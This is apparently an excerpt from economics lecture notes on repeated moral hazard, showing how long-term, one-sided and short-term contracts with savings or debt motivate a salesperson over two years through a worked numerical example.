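The running example follows the same pattern, although it has only two levels of effort. When she signs, a unit of utility costs the firm 1.5. A first-year success raises this cost by 0.125 and a failure lowers it by 0.375, and the change carries over in full to the second year. A second-year success then adds another 0.25 and a failure subtracts 0.75. The second-year changes are twice as large because they apply for only one year. The expected change at each step is zero, which makes the cost a martingale.

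Rogerson derived the inverse Euler equation without the first-order approach. His small change to the contract leaves the value of every effort plan unchanged, including plans to slack in the first year and work in the second, so it gives her no reason to switch plans. The argument needs much less information about how effort affects results, but the equation by itself determines only how to divide a reward between the years, and not how large the reward should be.

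### Rewarding success with an easier year

A firm that can vary how much work it asks for can also reward a first-year success by demanding less effort in the second year. *Income Smoothing as Rational Equilibrium Behavior?* argues that the best contract always includes some reduction in effort, because a lighter workload and higher pay are substitutes as rewards and a mixture costs the firm less than either alone.

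In the running example, the income effect can again make it profitable for the firm to let the salesperson coast through the second year after a first-year success. The firm could then pay her the same flat wage in both years, giving her a utility of 0.75 in each. Her total is still 1.5, so her first-year incentive is unaffected. If an order is worth 3, the firm saves 1.6875 in pay and loses 1.5 in expected revenue. It gains whenever an order is worth less than 3.375.

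The same paper claims that Lambert's condition for second-year effort is wrong because it omits a term for the effect of that effort on first-year incentives. The objection does not seem to hold. With pay held constant, the missing term depends on how a small change in second-year effort would alter the agent's expected utility. She has already chosen the effort that maximizes it, so a small change makes no difference and the term is zero. In any case, the conditions for pay are not in dispute.

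### When the result changes

Rogerson's argument depends little on what the agent hides. The *Notes on Inverse Euler equation and Savings Distortions* apply the same shift of utility to a worker who hides her productivity from the government, and get the same equation. The argument does require utility from pay to be separate from the cost of effort. If an extra unit of consumption changed how tiring the work was, moving utility between years would also change the agent's willingness to work. The firm must also be able to make small changes in pay in either direction, which a legal minimum could prevent.

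If the firm is also risk-averse, an extra unit of money is worth more to it in a bad year. *Dynamic Moral Hazard*, lecture notes from another course, gives the condition for this case by replacing the reciprocal 1/u′ with V′/u′, where V′ is the value to the firm of one more unit of money in that year. A contract without memory would then share the first year's risk as if the firm could see effort, which in general gives the agent the wrong incentive.

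Memory doesn't improve the contract if the agent doesn't care when she is paid. Suppose she has exponential utility over her total pay for the two years, minus a cost of effort measured in money. Spreading a reward over both years then gains nothing, and two separate one-year contracts do as well as a long one. Fellingham, Newman and Suh (1985) study such contracts in *Contracts without memory in multiperiod agency models*. This form of utility is convenient, but it implies that a person would be content to go without income for a year if the next year's pay made up the difference.

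When effort has lasting effects, the best contract may not reward first-year success at all. In Mukoyama and Şahin's model, first-year effort improves the odds of success in both years. Suppose the salesperson's chance of an order in the second year is 3/4 if she worked in both years, 1/2 if she worked in only one, and 1/4 if she worked in neither. Each year of work then adds 1/4 to that chance, so a second-year gap of 4 units of utility makes both years of effort worthwhile. The firm has to offer that gap anyway to get effort in the second year. Rewarding the first-year result would expose her to unnecessary risk, so the best contract ignores that result in both years.

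In general, Mukoyama and Şahin find that this happens only if first-year effort, after discounting, improves the second-year odds at least as much as second-year effort does. The inverse Euler equation still holds, but each side now has the same value after a first-year success as after a first-year failure. The firm may therefore have good reason to overlook a poor first year from a salesperson whose early work builds a client list.

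## What does it cost to retain an agent who is free to leave?

Under full commitment, the best contract promises the salesperson −0.75 after a first-year failure, which is less than her outside option of 0. Under one-sided commitment she would leave at that point. To keep her, the firm has to promise her at least the value of the outside option after either result:

U_S ≥ 0 and U_F ≥ 0

These second-period participation constraints join the first-year incentive constraint and the participation constraint that covers both years.

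### Solving for the contract again

The two earlier constraints still fix her total utility at 1.5 after a first-year success and −0.5 after a failure, so the contract can change only how that utility is split between the two years.

After a success, the best split is still 1.25 in the first year and a promise of 0.25. The agent already prefers this promise to leaving, so the new constraint makes no difference.

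After a failure, the firm would like to give her 0.25 in the first year and promise −0.75 for the second, but she would leave. The lowest promise that keeps her is 0, so the firm has to deliver the full −0.5 in the first year. A new recruit hired for a single year is also promised 0, so the second year follows the same one-period contract, with a utility of 1.5 for success and −0.5 for failure.

For any quadratic cost function the solution is

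u_S = ψ + (1−π1)ψ / [(1+δ)Δπ]  and  U_S = (1−π1)ψ / [(1+δ)Δπ]

u_F = ψ − π1ψ/Δπ  and  U_F = 0

| | Full commitment | Agent free to leave | Two spot contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-year utility after success | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| Promise after success | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| First-year utility after failure | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Promise after failure | −0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Average first-year pay | 1.297 | 1.121 | 1.4375 |
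| Average second-year pay | 1.484 | 1.730 | 1.4375 |
| Average total pay | 2.7813 | 2.8516 | 2.875 |

Full commitment saves the firm 0.094 compared with two spot contracts. When the agent is free to leave, the long-term contract saves only 0.023, so her right to leave removes about three quarters of that saving.

The agent's expected utility over the two years is 0 whether or not she can leave, because the firm offsets a better second year after failure with a worse first year. The extra 0.070 the firm pays only compensates her for having her utility spread less evenly between the years.

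Average pay also rises more steeply, from 1.121 in the first year to 1.730 in the second. Most of the change comes after a first-year failure, when the agent pays a fine of 0.4375 that year and earns 1.4375 on average the next. Under full commitment she would receive 0.266 and then 0.453.

The constraint after failure binds for any risk-averse agent in the model. At a promise of 0, a unit of first-year utility costs the firm h′ at the failure level of the one-period contract, while a unit of promised utility costs the average of h′ over the success and failure levels, which is higher. The firm would therefore gain by promising a little less, but the agent's right to leave prevents this. As a result, the inverse Euler equation holds after a first-year success but fails after a first-year failure.

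### Where the loss comes from

Most of the gain from full commitment comes from spreading the punishment for a first-year failure over two years. This lowers the expected two-year cost after a failure from 1 to 0.719, a saving of 0.281. Spreading the reward after a success lowers the cost from 3.5 to 3.469, a saving of 0.031. Although failure is a third as likely as success, it accounts for 0.070 of the total expected saving of 0.094.

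The punishment is larger than the reward because a diligent salesperson usually succeeds. In the one-period contract, her utility is 0.5 above the average after a success and 1.5 below it after a failure. The saving from spreading a reward or punishment grows with the square of its size, so it is nine times as large for the punishment.

With quadratic costs, the agent's right to leave eliminates a share of the gain exactly equal to π1, the probability of success with effort. This share does not depend on the discount factor or the degree of risk aversion. If even a hard-working salesperson landed an order only one year in four, incentives would rest mainly on a large reward for a rare success, and the firm would lose only a quarter of the gain. The firm loses the largest share in jobs where good work rarely fails and the contract relies on punishing failures.

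### Why rewards can wait and punishments cannot

When the full-commitment contract defers part of the agent's reward for a success, she would forfeit that part by leaving. When it defers part of her punishment for a failure, it in effect gives her a loan, which she could avoid repaying if she were free to leave.

The contract therefore has some memory, but only after a success, because the agent has reason to stay for a deferred reward and to leave before a deferred punishment.

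The firm can delay the agent's reward until the second year only because it is bound by the contract. After a first-year success, it owes her a second year that costs 1.828 on average, although it could hire an identical newcomer for 1.4375. If the firm were also free to leave, it would end the contract at this point. She would expect that, so the promise of 0.25 would be worthless, and the firm could do no better than two spot contracts.

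Leaving a job is rarely free. She may have to move house or spend months looking for work. If leaving costs her k units of utility, the firm can lower the promise after failure to −k, and its loss compared with full commitment is

(0.75 − k)² / 8

for k up to 0.75. With k at 0 this gives the loss of 0.070. When k is 0.375, half of what full commitment would need, the loss is only 0.018. The first small obstacles to leaving thus save the firm the most.

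An exit fee would work in the same way. A fee of 0.609, or a debt of that size that she still owed after leaving, would lower her utility from leaving to −0.75 and restore the full-commitment contract. One-sided commitment therefore has to mean that courts won't enforce such a fee.

We must also assume that the agent cannot leave in the middle of a year, because after a first-year failure she owes the firm 0.4375 and would rather leave than pay. The firm can punish her in the first year only if a court will hold her to that year's terms.

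### When rival employers set the outside option

So far the outside option has been a fixed number, but most employees who leave join another employer, who has to design a contract under the same constraints. Phelan (1995), in *Repeated Moral Hazard and One-Sided Commitment*, analyzes a market in which many firms compete for agents. Firms are bound by their contracts, but agents can switch firms at the start of any period.

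Despite the title, his agents hide their income, not their effort. In each period an agent receives a high or a low income that only she can see, and a firm insures her. The firm wants to collect money from agents with high incomes and pay it to those with low ones. But an agent with a high income can claim that it was low, so the firm has to reward her for reporting it honestly, just as the salesperson has to be rewarded for landing an order.

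Phelan finds that competition leads every firm to offer the same contract, worth w* to an agent when she signs. A firm cannot promise an existing agent less than w*, because a rival would then take her, so in equilibrium no agent ever wants to switch. Free entry determines w* by forcing firms to break even. Only one value of w* is possible, because a higher minimum promise leaves firms fewer ways to provide incentives and makes every contract more expensive.

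Earlier models assumed that an agent who left would go without insurance from then on. Phelan objects that this would require firms to cooperate in shutting out anyone who had left one of them. He also sees no reason for a firm to distrust someone who has switched, because all agents in the model are identical and a bad history reveals nothing about them.

Insurance is still possible in this market for the same reason that the salesperson's contract can still have memory. An agent who reports a low income receives money now and a promise of w* for the next period, so she starts again on the same terms as a new customer. An agent who reports a high income pays money now and receives a promise above w*. She accepts this trade because extra consumption is worth less to her in a good period, and afterwards she has no wish to leave.

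However, this insurance can disappear if firms are much more patient than agents. Firms then want to pay generously at first and less later, which suits impatient agents when they sign. But if pay falls steeply enough, even an agent who has just earned a reward would do better to start again with another firm. No firm could then keep her on such terms, and all trade between periods may stop.

The floor also changes the long-run distribution of consumption. In models of this kind with full commitment, almost everyone eventually becomes extremely poor. Phelan proves that with the floor, consumption settles into a stable distribution that neither collapses nor bunches at a single level. A run of low incomes can bring an agent back down to w* but no lower, and she can rise again from there. In his numerical example, the long-run distribution of consumption is nearly log-normal.

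In this market, agents bear the cost of being free to leave, because firms break even whether or not agents can commit to staying. An agent who could credibly promise to stay would get a better contract at the start.

### How large can the loss be?

In the running example, the right to leave adds 0.070 to a wage bill of 2.781, about 2.5 per cent. Karaivanov and Martin (2018), in *Markov-Perfect Risk Sharing, Moral Hazard and Limited Commitment*, obtain a much larger figure for a long-lived agent with hidden effort, using parameters chosen to match American data on earnings and wealth. Competing insurers offer her contracts that she can leave at the start of any year. If she has no savings, being able to commit is worth as much to her as a rise of more than 300 per cent in one year's consumption.

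The value of being able to commit falls quickly as the agent gets richer and eventually vanishes. An agent with no savings would gain the equivalent of a one-time rise of over 200 per cent if insurers could see her effort. For wealthier agents, letting insurers see effort is worth more than being able to commit.

Much of the gain from commitment in this model seems to come from its use as a substitute for borrowing. The agents are impatient relative to the interest rate, so they would like to consume more now and less later, but they cannot borrow. An agent who can commit to a poor contract in later years can have a generous one today. The gain shrinks when Karaivanov and Martin allow some borrowing and grows when they make the agents more impatient. In the running example, the salesperson has no reason to bring consumption forward, and commitment helps only by making incentives cheaper.

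### When good work attracts better offers

In Phelan's model, an agent's outside option doesn't depend on her past performance, but a salesperson with a good record will often get better offers than one without. This makes no difference in the running example if a first-year success raises the value of her outside option to at most 0.25, because the firm promises her that much anyway.

Suppose instead that success raises her outside option for the second year to 2, while failure leaves it at 0. To keep her after a success, the firm must promise her 2 units of utility. The promises after success and failure then differ by 2, which is all the incentive she needs in the first year. The firm can pay her the same first-year wage after either result, and she will still work because success will earn her a better contract in the second year.

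Retaining an agent who is free to leave costs the firm 4 on average over the two years, compared with 2.781 if she were bound, because the firm has to match what rivals would pay. Her first-year wage is negative, at −0.4375, so she is in effect paying for the chance to build a reputation.

Grochulski and Zhang, in *Market-based incentives*, study this effect in a model where hidden effort permanently improves a worker's productivity, which rival firms can observe. They find that in the first phase of the best contract, the firm never cuts the wage and raises it only when the worker would otherwise leave. She works hard during this phase because higher productivity brings the next raise closer.

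After a long run of poor results, the agent's market value falls well below what her current contract is worth to her. She is then unlikely to leave, and the hope of a raise to match an outside offer no longer motivates her enough. The firm then has to tie her pay to current results, and her pay can fall as well as rise. If productivity tends to grow fast enough, this second phase becomes very unlikely.

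In this account, a contract may provide strong incentives even if its wage does not respond to performance. The result depends on effort having a lasting effect on productivity that other employers can observe. In the two-year model, the years are independent, so a good first year has no such effect.

### When the firm prefers to let the agent go

All of these contracts keep the agent from leaving, but retaining the agent is not always the cheapest policy. In the running example, a replacement with the same outside option costs the firm exactly as much in the second year as a salesperson who has just failed. If hiring is free, the firm is indifferent between them.

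If hiring a newcomer for the second year would cost over 0.094 less than the salesperson's spot contract, the firm saves more by replacing her after one year than by binding her for both. The newcomer's outside option needs to be only about 0.063 units of utility lower than hers for this to hold.

*A Dynamic Principal Agent Problem with One-sided Commitment* (Zhang and Zhu, 2022) develops this possibility in a continuous-time model with a fixed end date. The agent can quit at any moment, at some cost to herself. The principal then hires someone else, who can also quit. Agents differ in type, and the principal knows each one's type and market value.

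A contract can let the agent quit, or it can be self-enforcing, which means it always promises her at least her market value. Self-enforcing contracts are typically too expensive. One reason is that quitting is costly, so an agent will stay even when she is promised somewhat less than her market value. A self-enforcing contract can therefore give her more than it takes to keep her.

Another reason is that the principal in this model pays a continuous wage and cannot impose a lump-sum fine. Bad results can hurt the agent only by lowering what she is promised. Once that promise reaches the floor, it cannot fall further, so she has no reason to work until it rises again. The salesperson's contract avoids this problem because the firm can still fine her for a second-year failure.

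Zhang and Zhu find that if all agents are of the same type, the principal still prefers to bind the agent for the whole period. With several types, the principal may prefer the agent to be free to leave. In their example, two agents have the same market value at the start, but one becomes more expensive over time and the other much cheaper. The principal can't fire the first agent, but can write a contract with a pay cut halfway through, so that she quits then and the cheaper agent can replace her.

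The gain in this example grows without limit because the second agent's alternatives become so bad that he pays the principal for the job. This reflects the example's assumptions more than the situation of real employers. The salesperson's case shows that the general point needs only a moderate difference in market values. But Zhang and Zhu take those values as given, and competition between employers might remove much of the difference.

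In their model, the principal sees only a finite number of departures before the final date. Each new agent takes time to leave, because she starts with a promise equal to her market value and quits only when that promise has fallen below her market value by the cost of quitting.

A firm that can dismiss an agent has another option when the agent's promise reaches the floor. In *When to Fire a CEO*, the firm can end the contract after a bad result and look for someone new. In *Termination as an incentive device* (2023), Grochulski and Zhang compare dismissal with a temporary suspension, after which the agent returns to work. Suspension is better when the firm has poor alternatives to the current agent and the agent's alternatives are moderate.

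Wang (2011), in *Termination of dynamic contracts in an equilibrium labor market model*, allows a dismissed worker to return to the market and sign a new contract with another firm. In equilibrium, every separation is either an involuntary layoff or a voluntary retirement.

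## When can a series of short-term contracts replace the long-term one?

The long-term contract saves the firm money by moving part of the reward or punishment for the first year into the second. Savings and debts can do the same. If the firm pays the salesperson well after a success and requires her to save some of the money, she starts the second year better off, much as she would if the firm had promised her generous pay for that year. If she has to borrow after a failure, she starts it worse off. Between 1988 and 1994, several groups of economists worked out when a series of short-term contracts can match a long-term one, and found that it often can.

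### What only a long-term contract can do

A long-term contract can improve on short-term ones only if it sometimes commits a party to accept less than that party could get from a new contract, as Malcomson and Spinnewyn (1988) point out in *The Multiperiod Principal-Agent Problem*. If it always gave both parties at least as much as a new contract would, they could wait and sign the new one later.

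The two-year contract in the running example can hold either party to terms it would rather leave. After a first-year success, the second year costs the firm more than it would under a new contract. After a failure, the salesperson must stay even though the contract promises her less than her outside option.

Malcomson and Spinnewyn show that hidden effort alone never requires the firm to commit beyond the current period. It doesn't require the agent to either, provided that a short-term contract can punish her severely enough.

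The firm can do without commitment because it can pay a reward now instead of promising it for later, so the salesperson doesn't have to trust the firm to pay. But she has to save some of the money, because if she spends it all in the first year, the whole reward is again concentrated in one year, which is expensive for the firm. Salanie describes this as the principal dictating the agent's savings, so that the contract determines what she spends as well as what she earns. Stole's *Lectures on the Theory of Contracts* (1993) describes the same arrangement as a sequence of loan contracts.

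### The running example with savings

Suppose the firm and the salesperson sign a contract for the first year only. For each result, the contract sets her pay and the amount she must save or borrow at zero interest. At the end of the year, the firm makes her a new one-year offer, which she can refuse.

If she refuses the firm's second-year offer, she lives on her savings that year, or repays her debt out of whatever else she has. Savings of s then give her utility u(s). The firm has all the bargaining power, so its offer is worth exactly u(s) to her. To make her second year worth U, the first contract therefore has to leave her with savings of h(U).

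Under the best long-term contract, the agent's second year is worth 0.25 to her after a success and −0.75 after a failure. It is worth the same to her under short-term contracts if she enters it with savings of h(0.25) = 0.2656 after a success and a debt of 0.6094 after a failure, since h(−0.75) = −0.6094.

Her first-year pay has to cover what she spends that year plus what she saves. After a success, the long-term contract lets her spend 1.6406 and she saves 0.2656, so the one-year contract pays her 1.6406 + 0.2656 = 1.90625. After a failure, she should spend 0.2656. She borrows 0.6094 and pays the firm the 0.34375 she doesn't spend, so her pay is −0.34375.

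In the second year, her savings cover part of her spending and the firm pays the rest. The firm pays C(U) − h(U) on average, which is the price of effort worked out earlier. This is 1.5625 after a first-year success and 1.0625 after a failure.

| | After a first-year success | After a first-year failure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-year pay | 1.906 | −0.344 | 1.344 |
| Savings (debt if negative) | 0.266 | −0.609 | 0.047 |
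| First-year spending | 1.641 | 0.266 | 1.297 |
| Second-year pay after success | 2.25 | 1.5 | |
| Second-year pay after failure | −0.5 | −0.25 | |
| Average second-year pay | 1.5625 | 1.0625 | 1.4375 |
| Second-year spending after success | 2.516 | 0.891 | |
| Second-year spending after failure | −0.234 | −0.859 | |

(The figures for spending start from what she could afford without the job, so they can be negative.)

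The two contracts cost the firm 1.34375 + 1.4375 = 2.78125 on average, the same as the long-term contract. She also spends the same amount in every case, so she has the same incentives to sign and to work.

The firm's cost is 0.094 lower than under two spot contracts without savings, and the whole reduction comes in the first year. The gap in first-year pay between success and failure falls from 2.5 to 2.25. A smaller gap is enough because the worker can spread a gain or a loss over two years, which makes a gain worth more to her and a loss easier to bear.

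The long-term contract is equivalent to two one-year contracts with a loan between them, because the payments are the same if the firm acts as her bank. After a first-year success, the firm keeps 0.266 of her 1.906 and pays her 1.641. A year later it adds the 0.266 to her second-year pay, which raises 2.25 to 2.516 and −0.5 to −0.234.

### Why the debt matters

After a first-year failure, the salesperson can leave, but she would still owe the 0.609, so the firm doesn't need her to promise to stay.

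This makes the result less surprising, because a loan is also a promise that lasts from one year to the next and that a court has to enforce. But courts regularly make people repay their debts, while they will not make an employee keep working.

If the agent can save but not borrow, the reward for a success can still wait until the second year, but the whole punishment for a failure has to come in the first. The two one-year contracts then cost 2.8516, the same as when the firm is bound for both years and she is free to leave. This agrees with Malcomson and Spinnewyn's finding that only the agent's commitment can be hard to replace. Their condition that a short-term contract can punish her enough means, in this example, that it can leave her 0.609 in debt.

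Smaller loans also help, as do small costs of leaving. But if the borrower could escape the debt through bankruptcy, nobody would lend to her.

The example also assumes that the firm cannot hire a replacement for the second year. After a first-year success, the salesperson costs the firm 1.5625, while a newcomer without savings would cost 1.4375, so a firm that could hire a newcomer would let her go. She would lose nothing, because her savings alone give her the 0.25 she expected. The firm's expected total cost over the two years would fall to 2.6875, which is less than the long-term contract costs, but only because that contract keeps the same person in the job. A long-term contract that let the firm pay her off and hire someone else would save just as much.

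### Does second-year pay still depend on the first year?

Under these one-year contracts, second-year pay depends on the first-year result only because that result changes the salesperson's wealth. A firm that knew her bank balance could work out the right offer without knowing whether she had landed an order the year before. Her second-year spending, however, depends on the first-year result as much as it does under the long-term contract.

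*Dynamic Moral Hazard* goes further and treats second-year spending as the agent's savings plus a wage that doesn't depend on the first-year result. This splits the contract into two problems, motivating the agent and smoothing her spending. But the wage is the same after either first-year result only if her wealth doesn't affect the cost of motivating her. That assumption is too simple for the running example, where the gap in second-year pay has to be wider when she is richer.

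The contract also has to fix how much she saves. If she could choose, she would save more than the contract specifies, and the firm's second-year offer would be much harder to design if it could not observe her savings.

Few employers can control what their employees save. Salanie's best example is sharecropping in poor countries, where a tenant farms a landlord's fields for a share of the crop and can often borrow only from the landlord. The landlord then sets both the tenant's share and the tenant's debts. Salanie also considers a company as the agent, with its main shareholder or its banker as the principal, but finds this case less convincing because such relationships can have features that the model leaves out.

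### Contracts that overlap

If the salesperson can neither save nor borrow, one-year contracts cannot link the years, but two-year contracts can. In *Long-term, Short-term and Renegotiation*, Salanie and Rey (1990) study a relationship lasting many periods. At the start of each period, the parties sign a contract covering that period and the next, and a period later they agree to replace it. Neither party can end a contract early without the other's consent. Salanie and Rey prove that such contracts can achieve as much as a single contract covering the whole relationship.

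The method needs at least three years, because with only two, a two-year contract is already the long-term contract. Over three years, the running example costs the firm 4.3125 under spot contracts and 4.094 under full commitment. The full-commitment contract spreads the reward for a first-year success over all three years. After a success, the salesperson gets a first-year utility of 1.167, and the remaining two years together are worth 0.333 to her. After a failure, these values are 0.5 and −1.

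The firm can get the same outcome without ever signing for more than two years:

1. The first contract covers years one and two. Its first-year pay is the same as under full commitment. Its second-year terms are worth 0.333 to her if she succeeded in the first year and −1 if she failed.
2. Before the second year begins, the firm offers to replace those terms with a new contract covering years two and three. If she refuses, the old terms apply in year two, and in year three she gets a spot contract worth 0. To be accepted, the new contract therefore has to be worth 0.333 or −1 over the two years.
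3. The firm picks the cheapest contract that meets this condition, which is the one that full commitment would have prescribed for the last two years.

Replacing the old terms lowers the firm's average cost of the last two years from 3.403 to 3.295 after a first-year success, and from 1.625 to 1.406 after a failure. The second-year terms in the first contract therefore never take effect, and only determine what she gets if she turns down the new offer.

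Stole explains that a two-period contract of this kind works like a loan or savings account with the principal. A salesperson who failed in the first year starts the second owing the firm 1 unit of utility, and one who succeeded starts with a credit of 0.333 units.

But overlapping contracts still require some commitment from her. With a promise of −1, she would rather leave than stay for the second year, so the contract has to prevent her from leaving. It binds her for less time than full commitment would, but she is no freer to leave while it lasts. With monitored debt, she can leave at the end of any year.

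### The conditions

Salanie and Rey's proof has three conditions, the first of which is that payments are not too limited. In the three-year example, the second-year terms must be able to leave the salesperson 1 unit below her outside option. If the law or her poverty prevented this, the contract could not carry forward the whole punishment.

The parties' objectives must also conflict, so that one can gain only at the other's expense. If a slightly less harsh promise made the salesperson better off and also raised the firm's profit, both would agree to soften the punishment when the time came, and she would know this when deciding whether to work. In the running example their objectives conflict because every increase in her utility costs the firm money.

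The last condition is that neither party has relevant private information when they sign a new contract. This rules out adverse selection but allows hidden effort, as long as effort in one period doesn't affect results or preferences in another. The salesperson knows how hard she worked last year and the firm does not, but this gives her no advantage because it doesn't help her predict the coming year.

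In *Short-term contracts and long-term agency relationships*, Fudenberg, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1990) obtain a similar result for an agent who can use the credit market. According to Stole, they assume that contracts can use all public information, that both parties know each other's preferences and the technology whenever they sign a new contract, and that the agent has perfect access to credit. They also need a condition on how much one party must give up to make the other better off. It holds, for example, if the agent's utility adds up over time and has no lower limit, so the principal can always punish her more.

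The running example doesn't meet this last description, because square-root utility cannot fall below −2. The two-year result still holds because the harshest outcome the contract needs is −1.25. Utility with no lower limit guarantees that a severe enough punishment is always available, but a particular contract may only need punishments that are possible even with a limit.

In another paper called *Repeated Moral Hazard*, Chiappori, Macho-Stadler, Rey and colleagues (1994) find two necessary conditions for spot contracts to achieve the long-term optimum. The long-term contract must be renegotiation-proof, meaning that the parties never reach a point where both would prefer to replace it. Spot contracts must also let the agent smooth her consumption efficiently.

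The two-year contract meets the condition on renegotiation if the parties can rewrite it only between the two years, and not after she has worked but before the result is known. When the second year begins, the contract already keeps the firm's promise at the lowest cost, so any change that helped one party would hurt the other. Since the parties would never agree to a change, Salanie concludes that, in this model, long-term commitment (which allows revision by agreement) is as good as full commitment (which doesn't).

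Without savings, spot contracts fail the condition on smoothing because nothing carries part of a first-year gain or loss into the second year. Letting the contract fix her savings solves this problem. In this model, the only advantage of a long-term contract over spot contracts is therefore that it can shift her income between years.

### When the agent knows something the firm does not

These results all require the firm to know how the salesperson values any contract it might offer for the second year. Fernandes and Phelan explain in *A recursive formulation for repeated agency with history dependence* that the firm knows this because they assume that nothing outside the contract links the two years. If first-year effort affects the second year in some other way, a salesperson who shirked in the first year may value the same second-year contract differently from one who worked.

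A single promised utility is then not enough to describe what she is owed under the contract. Fernandes and Phelan add a second number, the utility that the same second-year contract would give to an agent who had coasted. The contract must give the promised utility to an agent who worked and no more than the second number to one who coasted. They call the second requirement a threat-keeping constraint. The second number matters in the first year because it is part of what she expects if she coasts.

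The two numbers are equal when the years are independent. They differ if effort has lasting effects or if the parties are still learning about the job, and in either case a series of short-term contracts may fail to replace the long-term one.

#### Effort with lasting effects

In the earlier case, where each year of work adds 1/4 to the salesperson's chance of a second-year order, the best long-term contract ignores the first-year result. It pays her a flat 1.25 in the first year and gives her a utility of 2 for a second-year success and −2 for a failure. The total cost is 3.25.

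If she worked in the first year, the second year is worth 0 to her after subtracting the cost of effort. If she coasted, it is worth −1, because her chance of success is lower by 0.25 and success is worth 4 more than failure. Coasting in the first year saves her 1 unit of effort, so the prospect of losing 1 in the second year is just enough to make her work.

Under one-year contracts, the threat disappears. The firm assumes that she worked in the first year and makes a second-year offer that is worth 0 to someone who did. If she coasted, the offer is worth −1 to her, so she turns it down and takes her outside option of 0. She is then no worse off in the second year than if she had worked in the first.

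Savings and debts don't solve this problem. Whatever she has in the bank, she can leave with it, and it is worth the same to her whether or not she worked. The firm can therefore motivate first-year effort only by rewarding the first-year result, which exposes her to a risk that the long-term contract avoids. Two spot contracts cost 3.4375. If the firm can make her save part of her reward after a first-year success, the cost falls to 3.414, which is still well above 3.25. (Debt cannot help here, because a second-year failure already leaves her at −2, the lowest utility the example allows.)

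Mukoyama and Şahin avoid this difficulty by assuming that both sides commit to the long-term contract, so the agent cannot leave after the first period. Even then, the contract is harder to design than when periods are independent. The agent has eight plans to choose from, since she can work or coast in the first period and again after either first-period result. The contract has to make working throughout at least as good for her as each of the other seven. When periods are independent, the firm can check her incentives one period at a time, because coasting in the first period doesn't change how much she gains from working in the second.

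#### Learning how hard the job is

Private knowledge can also arise when neither party knows at first how difficult the job is. Bhaskar and Mailath (2016), in *The Curse of Long Horizons*, study a firm that can offer only spot contracts and learns about the job from the results. Their motivating example is new equipment, where the firm and its workers have to find out what standard of output is reasonable. Adjusting the standard after each year's results is efficient, but workers who expect this have a reason to hold back, a problem economists call the ratchet effect.

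Bhaskar and Mailath assume that any result that suggests hard work also suggests an easy job. They also assume that learning about the job does not change the agent's outside option. The second assumption would not hold if the results revealed her general talent, which other employers would pay for.

Suppose the salesperson takes over a new territory that is equally likely to be easy or hard. In an easy territory, she lands an order with probability 7/8 if she works and 3/8 if she coasts. In a hard one, the probabilities are 5/8 and 1/8. Averaged over the two types of territory, they are 3/4 if she works and 1/4 if she coasts, as in the running example. The table shows the probability she should assign to the territory being easy, given whether she worked and whether she landed an order.

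| | If she worked | If she coasted |
|---|---|---|
| After an order | 7/12 | 3/4 |
| After no order | 1/4 | 5/12 |

The firm expects her to work, so it always uses the column for working. If she coasted and got no order, the firm attributes too much of the failure to the territory. If she coasted and still got an order, she has stronger evidence than the firm that the territory is easy. In both cases, the probability she assigns to the territory being easy is higher than the firm's by 1/6.

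The firm then makes a second-year offer that would be just good enough if her territory were as hard as the firm believes. She knows that her chance of success is 1/24 higher than the firm thinks, and success is worth 2 units more to her than failure. Coasting in the first year therefore gains her an extra 1/12 of a unit, on average, in the second.

The firm has to offset this gain with a larger first-year reward, which raises the first-year gap in utility from 2 to 2.17 and the price of risk that year from 0.1875 to 0.220. Bhaskar and Mailath prove that the firm always needs stronger first-period incentives under their assumptions. On average, coasting makes the firm too pessimistic about the job, so the agent is more optimistic than the firm after at least one result. If she is more pessimistic after some other result, she can refuse the new offer and lose nothing.

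A long-term contract doesn't necessarily do better. In this example, it would also have to make success worth 2 more than failure in the second year, so a salesperson who had coasted would still gain 1/12. One-year contracts with fixed savings therefore cost the same as the long-term contract. *Dynamic Moral Hazard, Learning and Belief Manipulation* (Bhaskar, 2012) finds that full commitment helps when coasting could leave the agent more pessimistic than the firm, because she can no longer leave. But it also finds cases in which a long-term contract improves on short-term ones only by smoothing consumption. Much of the cost of learning therefore comes from hidden effort rather than from the lack of a long-term contract.

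The problem gets worse in longer relationships. Stronger incentives in a later period increase the agent's gain from being more optimistic than the firm in that period, so the firm has to strengthen incentives in earlier periods as well. Bhaskar and Mailath show that, under an extra restriction on how results depend on effort and difficulty, the cost of inducing effort grows at least in proportion to the time remaining. If the agent has logarithmic utility, a firm in a long enough relationship will not ask for effort in every period.

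Bhaskar suggests that firms might respond by moving managers between plants, even though the managers lose their knowledge of the plant they leave. A firm could also wait to ask for effort until it knows more about the job, or let the agent choose at random whether to work or shirk. If she randomizes, the firm knows that she may be better informed than it is, so it makes a more generous second-year offer. Because she expects this offer, the firm can pay less for first-year effort.

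### Can short-term contracts cope with private information?

In *On the Value of Commitment with Asymmetric Information*, Salanie and Rey (1996) return to overlapping contracts under adverse selection, where the agent has a characteristic that the principal cannot see. They show that even then, short-term contracts that the parties can renegotiate may do as well as a renegotiation-proof long-term contract. The terms for the next period have to give each type of agent the right utility if she refuses a new offer. Salanie explains that this is possible when the contract can specify at least as many different outcomes as there are types.

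The result is weaker when the agent has private information than when her effort is hidden. Her choices reveal what she knows, so the parties may later want to rewrite the best full-commitment contract. Short-term contracts match only the best long-term contract that the parties would not later want to rewrite, which may be worse for the principal than the full-commitment contract.

Spot contracts can fail to meet even this lower standard. They may leave the agent's consumption uneven, and she may hide what she knows because the principal would use it against her in the next offer. The principal may also want to change how much each type of agent earns from her private information once that information has served its purpose. A contract that extends one period ahead can prevent these losses because it limits how bad the next offer can be for the agent.

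## What if the agent can save or borrow in secret?

Under the contracts so far, the firm decides how much the salesperson spends each year. If she has a bank account that the firm cannot see, she can choose her own spending and would want to save part of her first-year pay. Those savings would make her harder to motivate.

### Why she wants to save

The inverse Euler equation makes the cost to the firm of a unit of utility the same today as it expects tomorrow. She cares instead about what a unit of money is worth to her, which is the reciprocal of that cost. Write X for the second-year cost of a unit of utility, which depends on the second result. Jensen's inequality says that the average of 1/X is greater than 1 divided by the average of X, as long as X is uncertain. The average of 1/X is her expected marginal utility of money in the second year, and 1 divided by the average of X is her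 marginal utility in the first. So

u′(t₁) < expected value of u′(t₂), given the first-year result

In the running example, after a first-year success, an extra unit of money is worth 0.615 to the agent now. In the second year it is worth 0.533 if she succeeds again and 1.143 if she fails, or 0.686 on average. After a first-year failure, it is worth 0.889 now and 1.212 on average in the second year. In both cases she gains by saving.

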